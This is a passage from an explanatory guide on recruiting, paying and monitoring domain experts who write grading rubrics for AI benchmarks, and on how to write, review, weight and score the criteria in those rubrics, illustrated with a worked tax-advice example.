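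This choice makes sense for a collection that ranges from technical documentation to history and shopping, with ideas taken partly from user forums. One group of people who are good at writing criteria can cover all of it. The drawback is that they may not know a subject well enough to write more specific criteria. In one of the paper's examples, a good explanation of a medical treatment should mention side effects or costs even if nobody asked. Any well-informed person could write that criterion, but naming the side effect a patient must not ignore takes someone who knows the treatment.

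The qualifications to require therefore depend on the errors the rubric has to catch. Generalists can write criteria for missing sections and unsupported claims, but catching a plausible statement that is false in one jurisdiction takes a specialist. It is less clear how much the extra qualifications improve a rubric, because none of these three projects set out to compare rubrics that specialists and generalists wrote for the same questions.

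In some fields, even excellent credentials don't guarantee that an expert suits the work. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the contracting firm Mercor, described one such case to Gold in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a CNN report from February 2026. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour publication, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. People disagree about what is funny, and Foody concluded that the work needed experts who understood how humour varies from place to place.

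### The firms that recruit them

AI developers often leave recruitment to firms such as Mercor. Mercor began in 2023 as a jobs site that matched overseas engineers with technology companies, then moved into recruiting professionals to produce training data because AI developers kept asking for them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been clients. By June 2026 Mercor's gross revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a September report by the Swedish publication Dagens PS. Mercor co-founder Brendan Foody says AI developers want three to four times as much expert work as the company can supply.

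Mercor's main rivals are Surge AI, which supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and Scale AI, which produced both PRBench and ResearchRubrics. The firms' workforce figures count different things. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work for it each week, according to Dzieza's March 2026 feature. Foody has said the company's network has more than 100,000 people, and Mercor's website advertises more than 5 million experts. Scale AI claims over 700,000 graduates. All these totals include people who do other work, such as describing video clips, so none of them measures how many lawyers are available to write rubrics.

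An AI interviewer usually screens applicants first. Katya, the former journalist in Dzieza's report, talked on camera to one called Melvin, which asked her specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor emailed her an offer. To accept, she had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software.

Mercor's *Medical Expert* listing, for a better-paid role on a six-week project, required a degree from a reputable medical school. Applicants submitted a résumé and a form, then had a 25-minute interview about their background, experience and motivations. This process is closer to PRBench's approach than to XpertBench's, although Mercor's help pages also describe skills assessments and paid work trials.

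Bianet, a Turkish news site, reported in October 2026 that AI interviewers in this industry also analyse speech, including hesitations and words per minute. This could favour fluent speakers over careful ones, much as readers in the studies in the previous section mistook clear explanations for correct ones. Bianet also reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, so if the rate applies to them, about 1.5 to 3 million people applied. Automated interviews cost the firm little, so it has no reason to limit them. The low acceptance rate reflects how many people want the work and isn't evidence that the interview picks the right ones.

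Once they start, contractors usually know the developer only as "the client". If they find out who it is, they aren't allowed to tell even their colleagues, and they can describe their work only in general terms. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a test isn't much use once its questions have leaked. But a lawyer who doesn't know what product a rubric is for has to guess who will read the answers. The secrecy also makes screening harder, since contractors can't show the next firm what they have written. Matthew McMullen, a strategy and operations executive in the industry, told Dzieza that it keeps pay down for the same reason.

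The contract can put people off too. Laura Kittel, an academic, thought that Mercor's terms gave an unnamed client free use of her past and future papers. When she tried to change them, Melvin emailed her that she couldn't. Mercor says in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, that the terms cover only work a contractor chooses to use in a project. If so, Kittel had less to fear than she thought, but a researcher with valuable unpublished work might want the contract to make that clear.

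### What a rubric costs

Pay depends heavily on the field. The rates below come from Dagens PS, which took the first three from Mercor's advertisements and the other two from Mercor's summary of pay data on job sites.

| Type of work | Hourly pay, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doctors | $110–250 |
| Finance specialists | $60–180 |
| Lawyers | $60–150 |
| All AI trainers, average | $31 |
| Simple tasks | $12–25 |

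A few people earn far more. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, says Surge AI offers startup chief executives and venture capital partners up to $1,000 an hour for their expertise. Dzieza describes a much lower-paid Mercor project, tagging Instagram videos, where pay fell from $21 an hour to $16.

Mercor's advertised average pay has also varied. Its page for experts listed $111 an hour in September 2026, when Foody was saying about $125. Another Mercor page lists more than $95, and by late November its home page listed an "average contracted rate" of $90. The difference might reflect a fall in pay, a different mix of jobs or another way of calculating the average, so a budget should state which figure it uses.

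ResearchRubrics provides a rare public figure for hours. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues report over 2,800 hours of human labour for 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria:

2,800 hours / 101 tasks ≈ 28 hours per task

2,800 hours / 2,593 criteria ≈ 1.1 hours per criterion

The hours for each task cover review as well as writing. One person proposed the prompt and criteria, another gave feedback until both were satisfied, and a third reviewed the result independently. If the three shared the hours equally, each spent about nine hours on a task. The table shows what the same hours would cost at four rates.

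| Hourly rate | Per task | Per criterion | All 101 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $31, average AI trainer | $860 | $33 | $87,000 |
| $90, Mercor's average in November | $2,500 | $97 | $252,000 |
| $111, Mercor's average in September | $3,100 | $120 | $311,000 |
| $250, highest advertised rate for doctors | $6,900 | $270 | $700,000 |

The hours come from Scale AI's project and the pay from Mercor, so the table doesn't show what either firm spent. Scale AI's contributors were generalists, who may have earned less than Mercor's average, and a doctor might need more or less time than they did.

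The developer also pays more than the contractor receives. The investment research firm Sacra estimates that contractors receive 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue. If that share applied to a task with $3,100 in wages, the developer would pay between $4,400 and $5,200.

Scaling up adds more uncertainty. At 28 hours a task, a collection the size of PRBench, with 1,100 tasks, would take about 30,000 hours and cost about $3.4 million in wages at $111 an hour. But PRBench's rubrics are shorter, averaging about 18 criteria compared with 26 in ResearchRubrics. At 1.1 hours for each of PRBench's 19,356 criteria, the total would be about 21,000 hours and $2.3 million. Counting by task instead of by criterion raises the estimate by over $1 million, so a developer planning a project of this size would do better to time a few dozen of its own tasks first.

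The cost per rubric can also rise as models improve, because developers sometimes want rubrics only for prompts their model gets wrong, and experts have to find those prompts. A worker with a master's degree in linguistics told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week. By late 2025 he was lucky to manage one, because the models kept finding the right papers on even the most obscure languages. The mathematician Bogdan Grechuk, who trains models for Surge AI, told Fast Company that he writes problems he is sure no model will solve for two years, and that the latest ChatGPT then solves them in half an hour.

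### When the time allowed is too short

Contractors at Mercor record their hours with Insightful, a program that tracks what they do on their computers. Chris, a television writer in Dzieza's report, said it asked whether he was working if he stopped typing for a few minutes, and that Mercor could deduct time the program classed as unproductive. Experts may not type while they read a statute or think about whether a criterion is fair.

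Many workers told Dzieza that projects allowed less time and paid less as they went on. One retail specialist had to devise requests for inventory dashboards that a model would fail to build. Her target fell from eight hours a task to five, then to three and a half. Chris saw colleagues disappear from a project the day after admitting that they had exceeded the target time. He began switching Insightful off while he read instructions, and if he exceeded the target, he kept working without pay.

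Unpaid work also distorts the budget. Suppose a task takes eight hours, but the expert logs only three and a half because she fears losing the job. The shorter target then looks realistic in the firm's records, which it may use to price the next project. Experts who won't work for free have to write fewer criteria or check them less carefully.

Mercor's published policy is more generous than these accounts suggest. The company promises to pay for all legitimate hours logged in Insightful, even when the work is poor, but reserves the right to withhold pay if it suspects fraud. The promise doesn't cover hours worked with Insightful switched off. Other firms may have stricter rules. Victoria, a communications specialist who worked for a firm she didn't name, told Bianet that the client cut the time allowed for each task and that contractors weren't paid for tasks that ran over.

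A shortage of tasks can also undo careful screening. The number of people on Victoria's project tripled, and tasks disappeared within seconds of being posted. Katya's colleagues on one Mercor project stopped whatever they were doing when a manager announced new work. Tasks then go to the qualified people who happen to be at their computers, and a hospital doctor on a shift will miss them even if she is the best person for the job.

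Sudden cancellations have a similar effect. Mercor paused Katya's first rubric project two days after she joined and cancelled it a few days later. Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter whose account appears in Longreads, was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. This happens partly because developers order a batch of data, stop while they see how it affects the model, and then ask for something slightly different or nothing at all. If the new instructions make each task slower, the firm's original price is too low, so the firm cuts pay or asks people to hurry. When work resumes, some of the people who had learned to write good criteria for the project may have left.

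Mercor told Dzieza that project-based work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and it attributed many of the complaints to people expecting a full-time job. In response to Fowler, it said it tries to give "as much notice as possible when these projects change". According to Business Insider, when Mercor ended the Instagram project, it offered what workers described as similar work at $16 an hour and promised in its email that the work would be steadier, with a higher limit on hours.

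Courts are now considering whether these workers are independent contractors. By March 2026, workers had filed three class actions against Mercor within six months, arguing that the firm controls them too closely for them to be contractors. Scale AI agreed in April to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included misclassification and unpaid waiting time. Mercor also faces lawsuits over a security breach that exposed recorded interviews and screenshots of workers' computers. The breach gives lawyers and doctors a reason to avoid this work if they keep client or patient records on the computer they would use for it.

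Some experts like the work. Alice Chiao, an emergency doctor who used to teach at Stanford, told CNN that she draws on real cases from her career and steps in when an answer could mislead or alarm a patient. According to the same report, Mercor's experts consult others in their field before writing their rubrics. A 61-year-old motoring journalist told the Wall Street Journal that evaluating AI articles had improved his own writing. People with complaints may be more willing to talk to reporters, so the accounts of bad conditions can't show how many rubrics are worse as a result, but they do show how a well-qualified person can end up writing a poor one.

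### Experts who use AI

The retail specialist eventually turned off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her prompt so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded like AI and, if so, to make it sound more human. Data companies all forbid this, and their employees told Dzieza that they struggle constantly to keep AI-written work out. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the firm had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI.

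If an expert uses a model to write a rubric without saying so, the developer pays an expert's rate for a judgement it could have got from a model almost for free. The loss is greatest on the errors that matter most, because a model that omits a condition of a tax relief from its answers will probably omit it from a rubric too, and the rubric will then give full marks to an answer with the same gap. ByteDance Seed also used models to draft XpertBench's rubrics, but disclosed this and had experts revise the drafts. When the use is undisclosed, nobody knows which criteria to check more closely.

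The firms say they use the tracking software to count hours accurately and prevent this kind of cheating. But it can't record what people do after they switch it off, and the specialist's last step was meant to fool anyone judging by style. Stricter enforcement can also punish honest people. Dagens PS cites a worker who said that a platform had closed their account over cheating they denied, leaving $3,000 of work unpaid. A short conversation would be fairer and probably more informative, because an expert who wrote a criterion should be able to explain why it matters and give an example of an answer that fails it.

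Paying for the time a task needs would remove one of the motives. At $90 an hour, cutting a task from eight hours to three and a half saves $405. The developer makes that saving once, but may use the rubric to grade thousands of answers.

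## Writing and reviewing the task and its criteria

A tax adviser hired by a developer has to write a question, decide what a good answer would contain, and turn this into criteria that someone else can apply without her. In most projects, another expert then reviews the result. Writing a good rubric is hard because bad advice can score highly even when every criterion is true and sensible.

### Taking a task from real work

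Akyürek and colleagues asked PRBench's contributors for questions that experts in their field would care about or that clients had put to them, and discouraged exam-style questions with no practical consequences. For *ProfBench*, a collection of 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, researchers at Nvidia wanted assignments that a professional might give a junior colleague, expecting a report of several pages in return. Each writer also had to explain briefly where the idea came from.

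An exam question usually indicates which rule it is testing, but a client often doesn't know which rule applies and may leave out the fact that matters most. A task taken from practice therefore also tests whether the model can work out which rule applies. Such tasks can expose confidential information, so ProfBench barred documents that weren't on the public internet. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) had clinicians write scenarios like the cases they handle, but with invented patients.

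Real questions also depend on facts about the client. In the earlier example, an owner is thinking of moving her company's property into a holding company. If the adviser bases a task on this but leaves out the country, who owns the shares or whether she plans to sell, two opposite answers can both be right, and no criterion can fairly reward one over the other.

The adviser can add the facts, to test whether the model can recall and apply the law, or leave them out on purpose, to test whether it can detect the gap. If they are left out, the rubric should reward a question about them, stated assumptions or a set of alternatives. PRBench has a category of criteria for this called "handling uncertainty". In one sample request from ResearchRubrics, by Sharma and colleagues, someone wants to change careers to a field with strong growth but doesn't mention skills, savings or location.

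Experts can easily forget to specify the jurisdiction, because most work in the same one every day. PRBench, which covers 114 countries and dependencies, encouraged contributors to hint at it. The wiretapping question, for example, opens with "In New Hampshire". Without a hint, if a model applies American law when the expert had Ireland in mind, its only mistake may be guessing the wrong country, which a chatbot that knows the user's location might avoid. The date matters for the same reason, since the next budget can change a tax relief.

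With the gaps filled, the owner says where and when she is asking. She explains that she owns all of a company, wants to move its warehouse into a new holding company this year, and hopes to sell the trading business in three years. She asks whether to go ahead and how much she would save. As before, the move saves 40,000 euros a year, but if either company changes hands within five years, she loses the relief and owes 120,000 euros of tax.

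In about 30% of PRBench's tasks, including the treasury one, the expert first talks to an AI model for up to ten turns and then writes the rubric for the final answer. This is closer to how people use chatbots. But the model's earlier replies become part of the task, so if they contain errors, the expert has to decide whether a good final answer should correct them.

### Deciding what a good answer contains

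The clinicians in the study by Ismail and colleagues drafted an ideal answer to each scenario, which became the basis for the criteria. An expert who writes a full answer has to make decisions that they could avoid by listing topics. In one scenario, a patient with a ruptured aortic aneurysm is in a district hospital without vascular surgeons, and the doctor must quickly decide whether to transfer them. The rubric requires a clear statement that nobody should attempt resuscitation if the patient's circulation fails on the way. A criterion such as "discusses the risks of transfer" would have covered the same subject without requiring a decision about resuscitation.

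In the ideal answer, the tax adviser might write that moving the warehouse would save 40,000 euros a year, but that the owner would lose the tax relief if she sold the business in year three. She would then owe 120,000 euros, which would cancel three years of savings even before interest and fees. The adviser might therefore recommend leaving the warehouse where it is unless the owner is willing to sell later.

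The adviser can now separate what Sharma and colleagues call explicit requirements, which the owner asked for, from implicit ones, such as the five-year condition, which she didn't know to raise. When Sharma and colleagues tested three AI research agents, 45–50% of the failures were either missed implicit requirements or failures to combine information from several sources. The agents were much better at finding facts and presenting them clearly.

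The expert then writes negative criteria for likely faults. ResearchRubrics has negative criteria for factual errors, off-topic passages and content that the answer was not supposed to include. An example from Akyürek and colleagues deducts points for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code when it is irrelevant to the question. An expert who has corrected junior colleagues' work will already know many such mistakes, and a few trial answers from current models will show others.

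A negative criterion should describe something wrong that an answer contains, not something it leaves out. "Doesn't mention the five-year condition" only reverses the positive criterion, so it would penalize an answer twice for the same omission. "Tells the owner that she can sell either company at any time without losing the relief" describes a different and worse failure, so an answer that says this loses points in addition to not earning those for mentioning the condition. PRBench's criteria follow this practice and always check for the presence of a good or bad feature.

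### Repairing a bad criterion

PRBench has five rules for writing criteria. Four apply to each criterion, which should be:

- constructive, meaning correct, precise and free of misconceptions
- atomic, meaning that it covers exactly one thing
- objective, so that most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it
- self-contained, with all the information a grader needs.

The other rule applies to the whole list of criteria, which should be mutually exclusive, so that an answer doesn't lose points twice for the same mistake, and collectively exhaustive, so that they cover everything in a perfect answer.

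"Gives sound and complete tax advice" breaks all five. The adviser can start by making it atomic. An answer can be sound but incomplete, and "tax advice" here includes a calculation, an explanation and a recommendation. She splits it into "calculates the saving correctly", "explains the conditions of the relief well" and "makes a sensible recommendation". A developer could then at least see which part of an answer had failed.

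These criteria still aren't objective. One grader might decide that a single sentence explains the conditions "well", while another might want a page. The adviser changes the criterion to "says that the relief depends on who owns the companies", so a grader only has to check whether the answer says this.

The new wording is easy to check but too loose to be constructive, because an answer could meet it by wrongly claiming that the owner must keep both companies for life. The adviser rewrites it again, which this time requires a tax specialist's knowledge: "says that the owner would lose the relief if either company changed hands within five years of the transfer".

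"Calculates the saving correctly" isn't self-contained, because the grader has to know the right figure. The adviser adds the figure to the criterion, with an accepted range: "says that the transfer would save about 40,000 euros a year (accept 38,000 to 42,000)". ProfBench applies this rule strictly, because its model graders are given the answer and the criterion but not the original question. One of its chemistry criteria gives the required volume as 0.11938 litres, plus or minus 0.001. Another criterion in the same collection reads "Present findings clearly to allow for effective use", so the grader has to decide what counts as clear.

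Finally, the adviser reads the list as a whole. If she had also written "warns that the relief has conditions", she would delete it, because any answer that states the five-year condition also meets this criterion. She then looks for gaps and finds that no criterion covers the effect of the planned sale or what the owner could do about it.

| Repaired criterion | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Says that the transfer would save about 40,000 euros a year (accept 38,000 to 42,000) | The owner's question |
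| Says that the owner would lose the relief if either company changed hands within five years of the transfer | Implicit requirement |
| Says that selling the business in year three would lead to a tax bill of about 120,000 euros (accept 115,000 to 125,000) | Implicit requirement |
| Advises against the transfer if the owner still plans to sell in three years | The owner's question |
| Gives at least one way to keep the relief, such as postponing the sale | Implicit requirement |
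| Tells the owner that she can sell either company at any time without losing the relief | Likely fault (negative) |

The rules conflict even in this short list. An answer that doesn't account for the five-year condition will miss the second and third rows and probably the two after them, so it can lose points four times for one gap. Merging the rows would prevent that, but the merged criterion wouldn't be atomic, and an answer that stated the condition but got the bill wrong would get no credit for the condition. Careful weighting can reduce these problems but not eliminate them.

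Published rubrics break the rules too. PRBench's treasury rubric has a criterion worth 10 points for naming all four steps to take after a warning, so an answer that names only three gets none of those points. Other criteria cover some of the same steps in more detail. An answer that omits swapping weaker collateral for better collateral loses the 10 points and another 7, or 17 of the 124 available. In the New Hampshire rubric, three criteria worth at least 24 points together depend on whether a police officer in a public place can expect his words to stay private. A lawyer could defend them as separate steps in the legal argument, but an answer that doesn't address the issue loses the points for all three.

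The treasury rubric also has a puzzling example. Its criterion about working back from the point of failure gives "elevated LCR in excess of 186%" as a warning trigger, but a bank with a liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) of 186% is far from failing. The example could mislead a grader who takes it seriously.

Good examples in a criterion help a model grade more like a human. Sharma and colleagues compared criteria with and without a few short examples in brackets. For answers by Google's research agent, the examples raised agreement between the best model grader and human graders from 0.733 to 0.760, where 1 would mean identical marks. The gains for two other agents were similar or smaller. A grader may treat the examples as the only acceptable answers, so they should differ from one another and follow words like "such as".

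### A list, a tree or a checklist

In PRBench and ProfBench, experts write a separate list of criteria for every task, with 10 to 30 in PRBench and 15 to 59 in ProfBench. They can therefore build the rubric around that task's facts, such as the owner's plan to sell in three years. But each list also reflects its writer's standards, so one lawyer may require a named case where another would accept the principle. ProfBench's writers had to justify every criterion in writing, which lets a reviewer examine the reasoning behind it as well as the criterion itself.

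A flat list of criteria becomes unmanageable for a large project. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, by writing the code and running the experiments. Its rubrics contain 8,316 separate checks in total, with between 69 and 1,963 per paper.

The team arranged the checks as a tree. A broad goal splits into smaller ones, and those split again, until an expert who knows the paper could check each remaining item in less than 15 minutes. An agent that meets all the items under a goal has met the goal. One branch runs like this:

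reproduce the paper → implement its methods → build the model → build its encoder-decoder network → build the encoder → sort each reward into one of 32 bins, using a stated formula

Nobody could grade the first step at a glance, but a programmer can find the last one in the code. The tree also has separate items for writing the right code, running it and reproducing the paper's result, so an agent that writes correct code but never runs it still gets some credit.

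Two research engineers drafted each tree, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors then checked it, often over several rounds. The team had to approach 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. Authors know about steps that their papers leave out, but an agent can't reproduce a step that nobody has described. The team therefore put the authors' clarifications into an addendum and gave it to the agents along with the paper. Writers of other tasks can do the same when a reviewer has to ask for a fact before the criteria make sense, since that fact probably belongs in the task.

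Starace and colleagues write that many other versions of their trees would be "no less valid", even though the papers' authors had approved the ones they used. They also point out that the trees don't record exactly which items depend on which, so a single early mistake can still cause a string of failures.

A fixed checklist applies the same items to every case of one type, instead of using a separate list for each case. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for 11 types of task, with up to 100 cases each. Experts designed some of the checklists, and the team adapted others from established professional standards. The checklist for summarising civil rights lawsuits has 26 items, including the cause of action, its basis in statute or the constitution, and the remedy the plaintiffs want.

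The right answers differ from case to case, so they come from a reference answer rather than the checklist. In this example, the reference answer is a summary by a legal expert. A model copies out the relevant information from it for each of the 26 checklist items, or enters "N/A" if there is none. A model then does the same with the AI's summary, and a model grader compares the two versions item by item.

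Comparing content in this way catches errors that a list of headings would miss. Ruan and colleagues found that models could produce something for more than 67% of the required items, but the best model averaged only 26.8% when the content also had to match the reference. An answer with the wrong remedy would have earned points under a criterion that read only "states the remedy sought." The models are now old, but an answer can still cover a topic without getting it right.

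The reference answer is also the method's main weakness. An expert has to write one for every case, and the grader treats it as complete. If an AI adds a correct detail that the expert left out, the grader may count it as unsupported.

| Structure | Suitable tasks | Example in tax |
|---|---|---|
| Separate list for each task | Varied questions whose answers depend on the facts | Whether this owner should move her warehouse |
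| Tree | Large projects with many parts that someone can check individually | Reorganising a group of 30 companies, with calculations and filings |
| Fixed checklist with a reference answer | Documents that professionals write repeatedly in a standard form | The explanatory note attached to a yearly tax return |

### Who reviews what

First drafts need a lot of correction, even when the writers are well qualified. ProfBench's reviewers flagged 41.4% of criteria as needing improvement at some stage. They approved the question before the writer began the rubric, and the rubric before the writer used it to grade three AI answers. In one physics task, the reviewer objected that several criteria relied on symbols and results from earlier criteria, so a grader couldn't apply each one separately. Grading the three answers is a further check, because a criterion that looks clear can turn out to be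 ambiguous when the writer applies it to a real answer.

For PRBench, a second expert in the field reviewed and edited each task and sent comments back to the writer. The tasks then went through an automated check for breaches of the five rules, and staff read a random sample. The faults in the treasury rubric suggest that these checks miss some breaches, perhaps because deciding whether two criteria overlap takes some knowledge of banking.

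The third, independent reviewer in ResearchRubrics also guards against unclear wording. Two people who have discussed a criterion for an hour both know what it means, and may not notice that they left some of that meaning out of the text. The third reviewer, much like a grader, reads the criterion without having taken part in the discussion.

*MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) required review on a much larger scale, with over 60,000 criteria for 5,200 invented patients, or about 12 each. Most concern questions that a doctor must ask before making a diagnosis. Models drafted the criteria from medical guidelines, and clinicians reviewed, filtered and annotated them. Filtering criteria is much faster than writing them, but it directs attention to the ones already listed. A clinician can easily strike out an irrelevant question about travel and not notice that a question about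 pregnancy is missing.

When experts reviewing the same criterion disagree, a project can decide by majority vote. This protects the rubric from one reviewer's odd opinion, but it can also remove a criterion that only a specialist understands. If two general practitioners vote against a criterion and a cardiologist votes for it, the cardiologist may be right, so it is worth reading all three reviewers' written reasons before counting the votes.

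Ismail and colleagues have a second clinician review the rubric for missing criteria. The expert and three AI models then mark every answer. If at least two models' marks differ from the expert's on a criterion, a clinician makes the final decision.

Asking clinicians to reconsider only the marks on which they and the models disagree takes little of their time and finds slips and unclear wording. But it doesn't check whether the criteria are correct. If a criterion contains a medical error, the clinician and the models may all correctly agree that an answer doesn't meet it, so the mark isn't sent back for review.

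### Checking for missing criteria

After PRBench's data collection ended, experts who hadn't written the tasks judged whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant. They marked "agree" or "disagree" for each, with a short reason, and accepted 93.9% of the criteria.

That is a good result, but PRBench has about 18 criteria per task, so at this rate the average rubric still contains about one that an independent expert would reject. If the rejections were spread at random, only about a third of rubrics would have none (0.939^18 ≈ 0.32).

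The 93.9% also doesn't measure whether the rubrics are complete, because the experts judged only the criteria they were given. Suppose the tax adviser had not thought of the five-year condition and had listed only the 40,000-euro saving and a few points about how to carry out the transfer. A reviewer could accept every item, for a rate of 100%, and the answer that costs the owner 120,000 euros would get full marks. A project could also raise its acceptance rate by deleting the criteria that experts disagree about most, which may include the important ones.

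A better test is to have a second expert write a list without seeing the first. Say that one adviser lists 18 requirements and another lists 16, and that 12 appear on both lists. Together they have found 22. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals they catch twice, and the same formula gives a rough estimate of how many requirements exist:

estimated total = 18 × 16 / 12 = 24

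So about two requirements are probably missing from both lists, and the first adviser's list lacks about six of the 24, or a quarter, even if every item on it is correct. The formula assumes that the advisers work independently and that every requirement is equally easy to think of, and neither assumption is quite true. Advisers with the same training tend to remember the same things, so their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. The estimate is still more informative than an acceptance rate, and a developer could make it for a sample of tasks instead of all of them.

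Another way to test a rubric is to write the worst possible answer that still meets every positive criterion and avoids the negative ones. An expert then explains what is wrong with the answer, which often reveals a missing criterion. Reviewers can also write a good answer that scores badly, to find criteria that are too narrow.

### Faults that survive review

Bundled criteria, which combine several requirements, are the easiest fault to find because they contain words such as "and" or "all of the following". Reviewers can also spot them in the results, where answers that meet most of a criterion's requirements score zero on it.

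A criterion copied from one favoured answer is hard to recognise because it is usually correct. Reviewers can spot it by looking for a detail that another good answer wouldn't need. PRBench's New Hampshire rubric gives 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a 2011 decision, as the prevailing law on recording the police. An answer that relied on a later ruling with the same effect would miss those points, although the client's defence might be just as strong. To accept both answers and keep the substance, the criterion could say "Cites a binding decision that protects the right to record police in public, such as *Glik v. Cunniffe*". The problem is worse if the favoured answer comes from a model under test. ProfBench criticises an earlier benchmark in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the criteria and the reference answers, and then received over 97% of the available points.

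Some rubrics go further and penalise the alternatives. The New Hampshire rubric classes any mention of pretrial defences as "critically detrimental", including suppressing evidence, the right to a speedy trial and time limits on prosecution. The expert may have seen these as distractions from a much stronger constitutional argument. Another defence lawyer might think suppression deserves at least a sentence when the police have searched the client's house without a warrant. As written, the criterion penalises that sentence as heavily as an answer that relies on suppression alone.

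When a rubric leaves out a legitimate approach, the usual sign is that an answer experts like gets a low score. ProfBench tries to prevent this by asking several detailed sub-questions in each task, which leaves fewer legitimate ways to answer. That makes grading fairer but the task less open-ended, and real clients seldom divide their problems so neatly.

Hidden assumptions often become apparent when every model fails the same criterion. In the physics task mentioned above, the reviewer noticed that the question didn't say how to express the final matrix, so a correct result in another form could have failed. The clinical study may contain a subtler case. In its obstetric scenario, every model failed the same 33 of the 38 most important criteria. One of these requires the answer to say that labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, is a "relative contraindication" in asthma, meaning that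 a doctor may use it if the benefits outweigh the risk. The models ruled it out altogether. They may have failed to weigh the risks, as Ismail and colleagues argue, but the rubrics are based mainly on British and American guidance, and a model following a stricter guideline from elsewhere would also fail.

Scenarios were kept only if the three models' average score was below 60%, to concentrate on difficult cases. But a rubric full of one clinician's personal preferences also produces low scores, so this filter can keep bad rubrics along with hard questions. To help tell the two apart, another obstetrician could answer the scenario without seeing the rubric, and that answer could then be graded against it.

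Even a rubric with none of these faults can go out of date. A ProfBench criterion about the companies with the largest US defence obligations in 2022 will stay true because it names the year, but a criterion based on "prevailing law" may soon be out of date. Ismail and colleagues record any guideline behind a criterion, so when a guideline changes, a developer can search for every criterion that depends on it. Without such a record, developers may first notice the problem when newer models score lower than older ones. If the government extended the five-year condition to seven years, a model that had learned the new rule would lose points on the adviser's rubric, while one that hadn't would still get full marks.

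## Setting weights and calculating a score

The tax adviser now has criteria that a grader can apply, but she still has to decide how much each one is worth. A formula then turns the grader's marks into a single score. Both the weights and the formula affect which answer ranks highest. The same answer can score 0.25 or 0.46 depending on how the expert words one criterion, and an answer that misses the main point can outscore one that gets it right.

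### Choosing the weights

PRBench's experts gave every criterion a whole-number weight from −10 to +10, excluding 0. They first chose one of six severity levels, each covering a range of weights, and then picked a weight from that range. ResearchRubrics has similar levels on a scale from −5 to +5, and also labels every criterion as mandatory or optional. An answer that misses a mandatory criterion is inadequate, while optional criteria separate strong answers from adequate ones.

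| Severity level | PRBench | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 | +4 to +5 (mandatory) |
| Important | +4 to +7 | +2 to +3 (optional) |
| Slightly important | +1 to +3 | +1 (optional) |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | −1 (optional) |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | −2 to −3 (optional) |
| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | −4 to −5 (mandatory) |

Choosing the level first lets the expert rely on her experience. The tax adviser knows that an answer without the five-year condition would be useless to the owner, so the criterion is critically important. She has no such basis for choosing between 8 and 9. Two advisers who agree on the level can then differ by two or three points at most. Akyürek and colleagues say they use this procedure to reduce noise and inconsistency, but they don't report a comparison with experts who chose numbers directly.

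Some indirect evidence from models favors weighting criteria by broad levels of importance rather than by numbers. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) used six collections of paired answers, with the better answer in each pair labeled, and had GPT-4.1 weight the criteria in several ways. With equal weights, the rubric scores picked the better answer 73.0% of the time, averaged over the six collections. Asking the model for numerical weights barely raised this figure, to 73.2%, while asking for broad levels of importance raised it to 74.5%.

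In the best method, which reached 75.7%, the model compared the criteria two at a time, and the weights were calculated from the results. An expert could do the same for a short rubric, but the 17 criteria in PRBench's treasury rubric would make 136 pairs. The study also can't show how much an expert's weights would add, since a model may not know which criteria matter most in a specialised field such as healthcare.

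Levels are less useful if the weights don't match them. In the treasury rubric, two criteria labelled "Important" have weights of +9 and +8, which belong to the level above. A developer looking for the essential criteria would find four by label and six by weight. Levels also mark a much sharper distinction than points do. Even when experts follow the scale exactly, the lowest essential weight is only one point above the highest non-essential weight in both PRBench (8 and 7) and ResearchRubrics (4 and 3).

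Experts can also set weights that rank the criteria in the wrong order of importance. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 expert-written rubrics for AI-agent tasks. For each task, a model played five specialists and judged which criteria were essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, the experts tended to give more weight to criteria that this panel considered less essential. Because the panel was simulated, the human expert may have been right in some of those 10 cases. A developer could repeat the check with real specialists, who would mark the essential criteria without seeing the weights.

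### From marks to a score

The standard formula, which HealthBench and PRBench both use, adds up the weights of all the criteria an answer meets, including negative ones. It then divides by the sum of the positive weights:

score = total weight of criteria met / total positive weight

An answer "meets" a negative criterion by showing the fault, so its weight lowers the total. Suppose a rubric has weights of +10, +7, +3 and −8. The positive weights add up to 20. A faulty answer meets the +10 and +3 criteria but shows the fault, and a sound answer meets the +10 and +7 criteria without it:

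faulty answer: (10 + 3 − 8) / 20 = 5/20 = 0.25

sound answer: (10 + 7) / 20 = 17/20 = 0.85

An answer that shows the fault and meets no other criteria scores −8/20, or −0.4. PRBench keeps negative scores when it averages a model's results and replaces only a negative final average with 0. Scores of −0.4 and 0.85 therefore average 0.225. If the developer first raised the −0.4 to 0, the average would be 0.425, and the harmful answer would lower it no more than a blank one.

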